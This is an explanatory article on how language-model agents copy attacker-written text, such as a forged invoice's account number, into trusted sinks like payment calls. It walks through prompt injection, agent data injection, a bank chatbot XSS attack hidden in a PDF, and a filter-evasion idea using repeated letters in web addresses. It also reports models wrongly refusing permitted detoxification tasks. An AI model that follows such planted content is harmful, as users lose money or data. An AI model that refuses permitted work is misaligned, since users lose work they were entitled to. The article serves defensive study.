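# How verbatim copying by language models carries untrusted text into trusted places

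## What it means for copied text to cross a trust boundary

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An AI agent combines such a model with software that lets it act on someone's behalf, such as by reading a mailbox, opening web pages, editing files or making payments. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, and the model repeats parts of it in ordinary work. For example, it may copy a name from an email into a calendar entry, or a line from a project's installation notes into a command. Copying is verbatim when the output reproduces a stretch of the input character for character.

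Users mostly want agents to copy text exactly, since a phone number with one wrong digit is useless. Copying becomes dangerous when an attacker wrote the text and the copy ends up where a person or other software assumes it came from the agent or its user. Such copies can end up in outgoing email, source files, an agent's long-term memory, summaries of earlier conversations, and the values an agent passes to its tools.

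### How an agent's input comes together

The program around the model, known as the harness, assembles everything the model reads. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The harness starts with a system prompt, where the developer lists the available tools and sets rules of conduct. It adds the user's request and sends both to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request to run some operation. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete. Tool arguments are the values the model fills in when it calls a tool, such as a recipient, a web address or a command.

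Each message in the collection has a role, a field that records whether the message came from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. The model receives the messages and their roles as one sequence of tokens, the short fragments that software cuts text into, and continues that sequence. A set of formatting rules called the chat template builds the sequence by laying the messages end to end. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that the template puts special tokens at the start and end of each message and writes the role as a word just after the opening token. Only the template can insert a special token, so if a web page contains the same characters, they enter the sequence as ordinary text.

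The stream thus contains enough information to tell a user's message from a tool's. Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's and the user's outrank anything in a tool result. But models judge the origin of a passage partly by how it sounds. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye et al., 2026) used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to estimate which role the model assigned to a passage. Text written in the style of a user still scored 76–88% on the paper's measure of "userness" inside tool tags. Attackers can make this weakness worse by forging the role markers themselves.

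Even if a model reads every role marker correctly, the markers don't record where copied text came from, because each role applies to a whole message. When the model copies a number from a tool result, the number reappears in a message whose role is "assistant". That role is accurate, because the model did produce the message.

### Boundaries, sources and sinks

MITRE's *CWE-501*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a trust boundary as a line through a program. Data on one side is untrusted, and the program treats data on the other side as trustworthy. Validation code exists to let data cross safely. The catalogue's example of a violation is a web application that stores a visitor's username in the session record before checking that the visitor has logged in. Other code may later read the name from the session and treat it as already checked.

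For agents, a trust boundary can be defined as a point in a system past which text carries more authority than it had before. For example, an account number in an email can't move money by itself, but it can determine who gets paid once an agent copies it into the recipient field of a payment call.

A source is a place where untrusted data enters a system. A sink is an operation that someone could misuse through that data, such as sending mail or running a command. Sources are often hard to isolate because trusted and untrusted data arrive together. In an example from Choi and colleagues, the mail service supplies the sender's address and the message identifier, whoever wrote the email controls the subject and the body, and the model receives all four in a single tool result.

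### The invoice

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to pay this month's invoice from a paper supplier. The agent searches the mailbox and finds a message with the supplier's name and the expected layout and amount. An attacker sent it, and the account number at the bottom is the attacker's. The email contains no instructions to the agent. The model copies the amount and account number exactly into a payment call. The payment tool confirms that the account number is valid and sends the money.

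The email body is the source, the payment tool is the sink, and the trust boundary lies at the payment call. The call turns the digits from an unknown writer's claim into part of the user's order to the bank. This is called laundering, in which untrusted text crosses a trust boundary, its origin disappears, and the receiving side trusts it.

Conventional software has a way to keep the origin attached. Taint tracking marks data from untrusted sources and passes the mark to everything that the program computes from it. The programming language Perl has a taint mode that marks command-line arguments, environment variables and all file input. If a program copies a marked string into a new variable, the copy carries the mark too. If any part of an expression has the mark, Perl treats the whole expression as tainted. When a tainted value reaches a dangerous operation such as a shell command, the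 program stops with an error. (The Perl manual uses "laundering" for something nearly opposite, a programmer's deliberate removal of the mark after checking that a value contains only harmless characters. The term for a deliberate, checked step of that sort is endorsement.)

Perl can do this because its interpreter carries out every assignment, so it can track each value. A harness can't track values through a call to a language model, because no line of code connects the digits in the email with the digits in the payment call. Perl's cautious rule would still work, but it would taint everything the model produced after reading a single stranger's email, including the payment to an honest supplier. Some harnesses therefore label individual values.

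### Obeying, copying and leaking

Most research on attacks through what an agent reads has studied the best-known form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an email that tells an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and then delete them. *GreyZone* (2026) includes a test in which an attacking program writes the note on an invoice that a banking assistant will read, and a user then asks the assistant to find the vendor and the total and pay the invoice. The attack succeeds only if the assistant treats a stranger's note as permission to send the money to someone other than the legitimate vendor.

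The bookkeeper's invoice needs nothing of the kind. The model follows one person's instructions throughout, and the attacker supplies only a value that those instructions call for. Choi and colleagues have a notation that brings out the difference. Let *I* be the instructions, *T* the trusted data, *U* the untrusted data and *A* the attacker's addition, which always arrives inside *U*. A planted instruction succeeds when

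LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I* + *A*, (*T*, *U*)),

that is, when the model's output is almost what it would have been had the attacker's text been part of the instructions. In what they call agent data injection, the attacker's text takes effect as trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*T*, *U* + *A*)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*T* + *A*, *U*)).

The agent then carries on with the user's task, using the attacker's data. The attacks do this by forging structure. For example, punctuation in an email body might make part of it look like a second email from a colleague. Against agents with strong defences, planted instructions succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, while data injection succeeded in up to 50%. Those defences separate instructions from data, and data injection adds only data. The bookkeeper's invoice is simpler still. It needs no forged structure, because the account number is in the body of the email,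 where an account number belongs.

A rule that the agent must obey only its user would therefore not have stopped the payment. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls such a rule "instruction integrity" and defines it as requiring every action to trace back to an instruction from an authenticated user. The payment meets this requirement because the bookkeeper asked for it. The paper treats the movement of data between tool calls as a separate problem, which can occur "even when every tool call aligns to the user's intent". Most of its examples concern leaked secrets, but one resembles the invoice case, in that the agent writes to a file path it should only read from.

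The bookkeeper told the agent to pay what the invoice said, which authorised the supplier, but not the attacker, to choose the account. Qu and colleagues allow for this kind of delegation, as when a user tells an agent to follow a recipe. Whether it covers the account number depends on who wrote the number, which the copy does not record. Asking the user to confirm, as the banking assistant in *GreyZone* does before it submits a payment, helps only if the user compares the account with something other than the same email.

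In a leak, private data goes out to a place where an attacker can read it, whereas in the invoice case the attacker's text comes in and gains authority. Willison points out that leaks are easy when a system combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. One attack can work in both directions, for instance when a planted instruction makes a model copy a password into a web address. Each can also happen without the other. Credentials that an agent loaded while debugging can end up in an outgoing email, as Qu and colleagues note, and a payment to the wrong account need not reveal any secret.

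### The confused deputy

Security engineers knew a basic form of the invoice problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a short note Hardy published in 1988, tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and someone named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

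A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority on their behalf. In Hardy's diagnosis, the compiler had authority from both the user who ran it and the permission on its home directory, but it could not specify which one it was using for each file. He finds that checking file names would not solve the problem, because users had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file was not the only sensitive one. His remedy is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it.

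The compiler caused harm by copying a string, unaltered, from someone who lacked authority into a request that had it. A payment agent does the same with an account number, although the number comes from a third party and not, like the compiler's string, from the person running the program. Format checks fail here much as name checks failed at Tymshare. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) gives almost the same example, in which a check on argument types can reject a malformed account number but cannot determine whether an attacker's well-formed one is authorised. In the paper, the confused deputy is the software that runs the tools, if it checks only that the tool exists and the arguments have the right form. The paper proposes checking each call against a list of approved accounts, which the operator writes and the model cannot alter.

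### Output that another program runs

Injection flaws are the other older idea behind the problem. In SQL injection, a web application pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the input contains characters that end the data and begin a new command. In cross-site scripting, or XSS, a site puts a stranger's text into a page and the browser runs part of it as code. The standard protection is to escape the text, which means replacing special characters with harmless codes. An escaped "<" still appears on screen as "<" but does not open an HTML tag.

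Applications that trust a model's output reopen these security holes. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, part of a widely used list of security risks, covers insufficient checking and cleaning of model output before it reaches other components. Its examples include output that goes straight into a system shell, a database query or an email template, and it first advises treating the model like any other user. The entry fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition of the list, although, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), its scope grew to include terminals and programs that automatically fetch images or other resources. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight classic web flaws and concludes that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that was already unsafe, rather than creating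 the flaw itself.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of the chatbot at the security firm's own bank. A tester asked the chatbot to add a payee whose name contained an HTML image tag. The chatbot repeated the name in its reply, and the browser treated the tag as part of the page. The tester then added an event handler, which is code that the browser runs automatically, and the reply loaded a script from an outside server. The script could send requests to the bank as the logged-in customer. The chatbot did not always copy the tags exactly. With more complicated names, it more often escaped them, which made them harmless.

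So far, an attacker would have had to persuade a customer to type the name, so the testers hid it in a PDF invoice as white text on a white background. It took effect when a customer asked the chatbot to add the payee from the document. The testers also hid a request to show the "strange" name in full, so this version relied on the model following an instruction as well as copying text. Another version used the reference fields of two one-cent transfers. Bank transfers do not allow angle brackets, so the testers wrote them as "(lt)" and "(gt)" and relied on the model to decode them, which goes beyond verbatim copying. The customer's own prompt also repeated some of the instructions in that demonstration. Within two days of the report, the bank had changed the chatbot so that its replies appeared to be escaped every time.

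Escaping worked because the harm depended on the browser reading data as code. It would not protect the bookkeeper, because an account number has no special characters to escape and the payment tool reads it as its designers intended. To stop that payment, the software would need either a record of where the number came from or a trusted copy to compare it with.

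## How exactly language models copy

The invoice attack works only if the model reproduces the attacker's account number exactly. A language model has no separate copy command, so it predicts a copied string one token at a time, like any other text, and any of those predictions can be wrong. For example, the bank chatbot sometimes altered the HTML tags it repeated by escaping them. How often such errors occur depends heavily on the string.

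### How a model finds the next token

Most current language models are transformers, networks that contain many small components called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head gives weights to earlier positions and draws information from those with the highest weights. Two kinds of head form the induction circuit, which does much of the copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* describes how the circuit works. Previous-token heads store, at each token, which token came before it. An induction head then compares the current token with these records, attends to a position where they match, and copies the token there into the prediction.

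Suppose an email contains the reference number 4 1 9 6 2, with each digit as one token, and the model has copied "4 1 9" so far. The model's representation of the 6 in the email includes the fact that a 9 precedes it. The induction head matches the latest token in the copy, 9, with that information, reads the 6, and makes 6 the likely next token. The model then copies the 2 in the same way. This process doesn't count digits or track that the 6 comes fourth.

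Now change the number to 4 1 9 6 1 2. After the model has copied "4 1", both the 9 and the final 2 in the email carry the record "preceded by 1". The model can't tell them apart by matching one token, but it can by matching two, because only the 9 follows "4 1". *Repeat After Me* (2024), by Jelassi and colleagues, proves that a two-layer transformer can copy very long strings by matching the last *n* tokens, provided that no sequence of *n* tokens occurs twice.

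For random text, *n* can be small. In a random string of 3,000 lower-case letters, the chance that any six-letter sequence repeats is only about 1.5%. In the string 1 1 1 1 1 1, by contrast, all stretches of the same length are identical, so the last few tokens don't determine the current position or how many 1s remain.

### Long strings with many repeats

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether five leading models fail on such strings: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus. At least three of them ran with step-by-step reasoning off or set to low.

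In the binary-copy task, the model had to reproduce a string made up of two different symbols. Some strings were 95% "a" and 5% "b", which produces long runs of a's. The rest were built recursively, by starting with one symbol and then repeatedly writing the string so far, a random symbol, and the string so far again. For example, 0 might grow into 010 and then 0100010. The task used 50 strings in each of five length ranges, from 128–255 symbols up to 2,048–4,095, and a single wrong symbol counted as failure.

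The other task was closer to agents' everyday work. The model received a comma-separated list of readings from a simulated physics experiment and had to turn it into a Python list. The readings repeated in cycles of two to ten values. There were 50 lists each of 200, 300, 400 and 500 readings.

All five models failed on a substantial share of inputs, although every input fitted easily within their limits. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%. In a further test, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 symbols and varied only the repetition. They repeated a block of four to ten symbols until it filled the string, then flipped each symbol with a fixed probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6 Plus all copied less accurately when more of the repetition was left intact.

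A model could avoid the problem by copying by position, so that the 400th output token comes from the 400th input token. Wen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of doing this to positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents where each token stands. The most common kind, RoPE, makes attention depend on the distance between two tokens, which suits rules such as "read the token three places back". But when a model copies a string, the distance between a token and its original is roughly the string's length, so no fixed distance works for every string. Matching the recent context doesn't require calculating this distance, and it works on most text.

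Experiments with small models support this account. Wen and colleagues proved that two layers with RoPE can represent copying by position, at least up to some length, but the trained models did not rely on position alone. Models trained only on uniformly random strings copied those perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, as expected if they copy by matching context. In another small model, some attention went to the markers around the string, which can serve as reference points for position, and some followed the pattern of an induction head. The position signal failed beyond the lengths seen in training, and the induction pattern led to wrong tokens where the string repeated itself. Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models combine the same two methods. This fits the results, but they did not examine the internals of any of the five commercial models.

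They also built an alternative encoding, 2D-RoPE, which gives each token a row and a column and starts a new row at every line break. If the copy begins on a new line, each token is in the same column as its original or a fixed number of columns away, however long the string is. On strings dominated by one symbol, the accuracy of a 1.4-billion-parameter RoPE model fine-tuned on copying dropped from 99.6% at a length of 1K to 26.8% at 2K and zero at 4K. A 2D-RoPE model of the same size, also fine-tuned on copying, scored 100% at 1K and 2K and 92% at 4K.

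### Knowing when to stop

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared hard strings with random ones. The strings were 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 characters long and had one of three degrees of repetition: random letters, blocks of a single letter that averaged about 100 characters, or one letter throughout. Each combination had 50 trials. The models were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with two reasoning settings, plus DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5.

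These models copied random strings almost perfectly. They sometimes failed badly on repeated letters, either running on far too long or stopping early. In the most extreme case, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when the prompt contained 300 b's. It also returned nothing in 69 of 250 single-letter trials and 43 of 250 trials with blocks, but never with random letters.

When a model copies a string of 300 b's, the only difficulty is stopping in the right place, because local context doesn't show where that is. Tokens complicate the count further, since one OpenAI tokenizer turns 300 b's into 75 copies of the token "bbbb". *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a related failure, in which a model that should repeat a single word drifts into unrelated text. The paper links this failure to attention sinks, the tendency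 of models to give the first token a disproportionate share of attention.

Guo and colleagues proved that some transformers cannot solve the stopping problem for long strings at limited numerical precision. The proof covers models in which position affects only the attention weights, through a term that levels off with distance. As a run of identical tokens grows, rounding eventually cancels the effect of adding another. The model then makes the same prediction after 1,000 b's as after 1,001, so if it correctly copies all 1,001, it keeps writing b's instead of stopping.

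The proof doesn't cover RoPE, but small RoPE models had similar trouble. On strings of close to 2,000 letters, the longest they were trained on, they copied 97% of random strings, 81% of those with blocks and 26% of single-letter strings, though the last figure varied widely between training runs. A smaller model that encoded each token's distance from the start of the string copied all three kinds perfectly up to 2,000 letters. When Guo and colleagues moved this distance information to the part of the network that sets the attention weights, the model predicted every letter of a 2,000-letter run correctly but never predicted the end.

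### Contracts, articles, code and keys

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on material closer to what agents handle than text with 300 b's. The four tasks were to extract clauses from a contract into JSON (a standard format for structured data), quote a passage from a scientific article, explain and then reproduce a piece of Python code, and copy a synthetic private key made of random characters. The table shows how often the output matched the expected text exactly.

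| Model | Contracts | Articles | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56% | 77% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42% | 80% | 91% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33% | 80% | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Ministral-8B | 19% | 41% | 96% | 43% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro did best on the keys, which have no meaning to help it copy them, and worst on the contracts. If reproducing characters were its main difficulty, the order should be reversed. The contract task also requires the model to find several clauses, decide where each one ends and write the line breaks in JSON's notation, and an error in any clause makes the whole answer wrong. Fine-tuning on 658 examples raised Qwen3-8B's contract score from 16% to 96%. This suggests that the model had mostly lacked the expected format and boundaries, since so little training would be unlikely to teach it to copy.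 The article scores may also be too low. The paper's sample answer omits a citation number that appears in the source passage, so a faithful copy would not match.

Some failures were clearly copying errors. In one key, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv". In one article, a model stopped after a sentence ending with a supplier's name and town, and left out the next sentence.

### Forcing the output to follow the source

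Zhang and colleagues found that errors cluster where the model is close to undecided. They measured this with the source margin,

Δ = *o*[*x*] − max *o*[*v*] over all tokens *v* other than *x*,

where *x* is the next token in the source and *o* gives the model's score for each possible next token. Most correctly copied tokens win by a wide margin. Wrong characters tend to appear where the margin falls slightly below zero. Overruns tend to appear where it remains slightly above zero even though the passage has ended.

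Their remedy, CopyGen, is a form of copy-constrained decoding, which steers the choice of tokens towards the source while the model writes. It adds three small trained networks without changing the model's weights. CopyGen first searches the source for the last tokens of the current output, which makes an induction head's search explicit. Once at least five tokens match, one network decides whether to start copying and another proposes how many tokens to take. The original model then scores the proposed stretch token by token, and the third network adjusts each token's margin up or down, which gives CopyGen a learned rule for where to stop. It copies the stretch up to, but not including, the first token whose adjusted margin is zero or below.

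Across Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B, CopyGen raised the average share of exact matches from 52% to 70%, and from 55% to 88% on random keys. It also produced text about 15 times faster, because it can accept many tokens at once. The results depend heavily on the rule for when to stop copying. A simpler method that always copied the longest matching continuation scored 93% on code but zero on contracts and keys.

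More exact copying does not prevent laundering, since CopyGen would copy an attacker's account number as faithfully as a supplier's. CopyGen does identify the places in the source that each copied stretch could have come from. The paper uses this information only to choose tokens, but a harness could keep it as a partial record of origin.

### Account numbers, addresses and commands

None of these studies tested account numbers, web addresses or shell commands, but the nearest evidence suggests that leading models copy them very reliably. Guo and colleagues' random strings of 30 and 100 characters are about as long as an account number and a long web address, and the models copied random strings almost without error.

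DeepSeek V4 Pro copied 248 of 250 random keys correctly, and the sample key in the paper has more than 600 characters. If errors were equally likely at every character, the model would miscopy fewer than one in 3,000 account numbers of 22 characters. On the same assumption, Qwen3-8B would miscopy about one in 70. These estimates are rough because two failures are too few for a precise rate and real errors are not spread evenly, but the gap between the models is large.

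Models seem to handle ordinary repetition too. Web addresses from one site often begin alike, and commands repeat options and directory names, so a model that copies by matching context could in principle jump from one to another. Code is similarly repetitive. The sample item in Zhang and colleagues' code task contains two error entries that differ in only a few words, but DeepSeek V4 Pro still reproduced 97% of the code passages. A long table of recurring values is a worse case, because it resembles the lists on which Wen and colleagues' models failed.

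The attacker usually chooses the string and can pick one that is easy to copy, so copying errors offer almost no protection against something like the fake invoice.

### What one wrong character does to an exact match

Copying errors matter more to defences that compare strings. For example, a harness might distrust any tool argument that appears in the web pages an agent has read, or it might check that quotations in a summary occur in the original conversation. A single wrong character makes the comparison fail. If a payment tool accepts only accounts on an approved list, it rejects a miscopied number, which delays payment to an honest supplier. If a filter searches for untrusted text and finds no match because of a copying error, it may let the untrusted value through.

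A copying error that gets an account number past the filter will usually make the theft fail too, because the number no longer matches the attacker's account. A planted sentence with one altered letter can still affect a model, even though it no longer matches the page it came from. A web address can also still work after an error, because whoever controls a domain can answer requests for any page under it. An attacker could therefore add a long run of one letter after the domain name. If the model wrote the wrong number of letters, the request would still reach the attacker, but a search for the complete address would find nothing. Models' failures on repeated letters suggest that this could sometimes work, though none of the copying studies tried it.

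Benchmark scores also understate how often a character-by-character comparison would fail, because the scoring ignores some differences. Before checking for a match, Zhang and colleagues removed blank lines and surrounding spaces, and Guo and colleagues removed quotation marks and spaces. In the list task, Wen and colleagues compared only the numbers. A defence can clean up both strings in the same way before comparing them, or accept a partial match such as a shared domain name. But looser matching brings false alarms, because short values such as "100" or "Monday" appear in both trusted and untrusted text.

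## When models repeat harmful text and when they refuse

A model that can copy a passage exactly may still refuse to do so. Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and this training can also affect how a model handles text that someone else has written. If models refused to repeat any dangerous text, some attacks would fail before the text reached a sink. But moderators, translators and historians have good reasons to process offensive material, and developers don't want models to refuse all their requests.

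### Is repeating a text as bad as writing it?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, is more lenient about text the user supplies than about text the model writes itself. It divides disallowed content into three categories. Prohibited content covers only sexual content involving minors, which a model must never produce, even when translating text the user supplied. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for causing serious harm and private information about people. A model may not write restricted content for any purpose, including research, but it may transform restricted content that the user provides. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is acceptable in settings such as medicine or history, and a model may also transform it when the user provides it.

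Transforming includes translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. The model may use only material from the user's input. It may not add missing steps to a dangerous recipe, correct the recipe's mistakes, or use a link or title to find the text. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should make the table, although it should refuse to look up someone's personal phone number itself.

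OpenAI reasons that a person who already has a text gains little from a transformed version, especially when ordinary software can translate or reformat the text. It also wants to support legitimate work such as content moderation. This wording dates from October 2025, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule in describing two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026.

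The exception depends on who supplied the text, not who wrote it. If the bookkeeper uploads a fake invoice, the invoice counts as text from the user even though an attacker wrote it. The exception fits less well when an agent finds the text itself in a mailbox or on a web page, because it covers only content that the user provides directly. Its rationale assumes that the recipient of the output already had the input, but an agent that copies a stranger's paragraph into an email to a colleague may be giving it to someone who had never seen it. OpenAI also limits the exception to information, so a model may not justify a prohibited action as "translating" what the user supplied.

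In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should judge the material as well as the task, as a conscientious human would. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They also cite the case of a man named Mehanna, whose conviction for supporting Al Qaeda covered, among other things, translating extremist books and videos into English.

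The two sides disagree mostly about which people to consider. OpenAI considers what the user gains, and a user who can already read a text gains little from a copy. Chu and colleagues consider later readers. In their example, a model takes an English description of ways to bully people and translates it into French, which can then do harm in French-speaking communities. OpenAI's answer, that other software could have translated it, is fairly strong for a common pair of languages. There is hardly any case for refusing to return an exact copy to the user who supplied the text. The case is stronger when an agent sends the copy to someone else, a situation neither side discusses in detail.

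### Nine harmless tasks with harmful material

To test whether models repeat harmful text or refuse, Chu and colleagues first needed passages that were harmful in themselves. They generated these with a model trained to comply with every request. The model wrote questions in ten categories, including hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The researchers kept 50 questions per category and had the model answer each one five times. OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for harmful text, flagged 1,357 of the 2,500 answers, and the researchers kept those. They averaged about 311 tokens. Two people checked a sample of 400 and, after discussing their disagreements, judged all of them harmful.

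The researchers paired each passage with nine tasks that would be harmless with ordinary material. Three tasks depend mainly on the supplied text, three combine it with the model's own knowledge, and three mostly use it as a starting point. One of these last three asks for posts about an invented ethnic group on the passage's topic. Nine models each produced 12,213 responses, and the Moderation API labelled each response harmful or harmless. The table gives the average share of harmful responses across the models.

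| Task | Main source of the output | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Supplied text | 0.512 |
| Summarisation | Supplied text | 0.400 |
| Polishing | Supplied text | 0.319 |
| Explanation | Both | 0.352 |
| Story writing | Both | 0.325 |
| Extension | Both | 0.268 |
| Dissemination | Mostly the model | 0.145 |
| Style writing | Mostly the model | 0.095 |
| Topic writing | Mostly the model | 0.071 |

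Models were more likely to produce harmful text when the task kept their output close to the input. To check where the harmful content came from, Chu and colleagues had another model rate how closely each harmful response followed the supplied passage, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations, summaries and polished versions averaged above 4.9, while topic writing averaged about 3.2.

The models differed widely. Another measure counts how many of the nine tasks led to a harmful response for a given passage. Llama 3 had the lowest average, 0.178. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest, 4.035, just ahead of Qwen3 with 3.942. Newer models were not always stricter, since GPT-5.2 averaged 3.195 and the much older GPT-4 Turbo 1.905. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.498. (The exact figure for Llama 3 is uncertain. Its average share per task was 0.043, which over nine tasks should give about 0.39 harmful responses per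 passage. It is the lowest on either measure.)

How often models gave harmful responses also depended on the subject of the text. Graphic violence led to harmful responses in an average of 4.8 out of nine tasks, and hate in only 0.9. GPT-5.2 averaged 7.25 for ordinary violence but 1.38 for hate. A model that seems strict about slurs may therefore still translate a violent passage.

Refusal rates can't be calculated from these figures, because a model can comply and still produce text that the classifier labels harmless, for instance by softening a passage while polishing it. The classifier also makes mistakes. When the researchers compared several classifiers with human judgements on 600 responses, two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers, matched those judgements about 80% of the time, and the Moderation API performed similarly.

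Whether a harmful translation counts as a failure depends on which policy is applied. OpenAI wants its models to translate much of this material when a user supplies it, so part of GPT-5.2's score may reflect intended behaviour. But a model that extends a passage with new harmful details breaks both OpenAI's rule and the one Chu and colleagues prefer.

### When models notice what they are handling

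Some models can recognise harmful material but don't check for it unless asked. Chu and colleagues gave six models 94 hateful passages to translate and had people label the results. When the prompt told the models to perform a safety check first, the harmful share fell below 0.05 for five of them and from 1.000 to 0.277 for the sixth, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models' verdicts matched their actions in more than 93% of cases, so they nearly always refused passages they had classified as harmful.

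The test was narrow because hate was already the category in which models produced the fewest harmful responses, and the six models tested did not include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Qwen3. Still, the result suggests that much of the compliance came from inattention to the material rather than an inability to recognise it.

In another experiment, more relevant to copying, the models wrote posts about a fictional character, using either only a supplied passage or the passage and their own knowledge. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced nothing harmful either way. The other four produced harmful posts more often when they used only the passage, and for GPT-4 Turbo the share of harmful posts was 31.9 percentage points higher. Chu and colleagues infer that models filter supplied material less strictly than knowledge from their training.

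Mixing harmful text with ordinary text also made refusals rarer. In one test, each input had ten segments of about 100 tokens, and the number of hateful segments varied. The harmful share for translation was 0.289 to 0.489 higher with one hateful segment than with ten for Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Position also mattered. Llama 3, the strictest model in the main test, produced harmful translations for 80% of inputs when the hateful segment was third of five. Agents often read similar material, such as an ordinary page where an attacker controls one comment or paragraph.

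Separate filters could also miss hateful passages when they were mixed with other text. Chu and colleagues put a classifier in front of each of the nine models and gave it the hateful passages, first alone and then among three news texts. With Llama Guard 2 in front of GPT-5.2, the share of harmful translations rose from zero for the passages alone to 0.957 for the mixed inputs. Splitting the input into chunks of at most 300 words before filtering lowered that share to 0.170. The Moderation API did much better, with harmful shares of at most 0.053 for mixed inputs and 0.011 with chunks. How much a filter catches therefore depends heavily on the classifier and on how the harness feeds text into it.

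### Refusals when models edit real posts

The passages in that study came from a model, and models may react differently to posts written by people. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine models were asked to improve real social media posts on contested topics such as abortion and feminism. Refusal rates ranged from 0.32% for Qwen3-32B to 8.89% for gpt-oss-20b, with GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.45%. When the models drafted posts from arguments that people had written, the rates were between 0.07% and 1.11%. Only some of the original texts contained hateful or offensive language, so the rates for those texts alone could be much higher. The rates also count empty and meaningless output as refusals.

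Refusal rates rise when every input is toxic. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to "detoxify" hateful and offensive posts while preserving their meaning. Because the task was to remove offensive language, the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake. They also counted partial refusals, in which the model rewrote the post but added moral advice.

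Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5% and depended on the collection of posts as much as on the model. Mixtral refused 3.7% of one collection and 32.5% of another. The second collection contained many more names of social groups, which Im and colleagues suggest made the models overestimate the harm. They also found that posts about nationality made up a share of the refused posts 1.63 times their share of all posts. For posts about religion, the ratio was 1.49. Swear words affected refusals less than the overall toxicity of the post did.

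Models could also respond differently to the same content in another language. When Im and colleagues translated English posts into Chinese, had models detoxify the text and translated the results back, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The request had the same purpose in both languages, so the refusals must have depended partly on the wording.

In content moderation, such refusals can let harmful posts escape detection. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) examines systems that translate posts into English so that an English-language classifier can check them for toxicity. Llama 3 sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, so the classifier never received them. A model fine-tuned for translation refused less often in every language tested. It would probably score worse by the standard of Chu and colleagues because it refused less often.

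A model can also comply with a request but change the text substantially. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* used a classifier to compare the stance of each original post with that of the model's version. Of the posts the classifier labelled as opposing feminism, it labelled 61% as supportive after Gemma 3 12B improved them, and 19% after GPT-5.6 Luna did. Some of these changes are classifier errors, since it labelled only about 82% of the human posts on feminism correctly, but errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the models. A low refusal rate in an editing task is therefore weak evidence that a model will reproduce the text it receives.

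### Exact copies and AdvBench's harmful strings

None of these experiments included a request to repeat a passage word for word or to put one into a tool argument. Translation preserves the meaning but replaces the words. Summarising leaves out most of the text. Polishing can keep much of the wording, but the model is expected to change some of it.

The ranking of tasks in Chu and colleagues' results doesn't quite support the conclusion that exact copying would produce even more harmful output than translation. Polishing usually stays closer to the original wording than summarising does, yet its harmful share was lower. Models might also treat a request to repeat a text as unusual in a way that a request to translate isn't. In an agent, however, copying is usually a small step within a larger task, and the user may never explicitly ask for it. A refusal rate measured in chat could be too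 high or too low for such copies.

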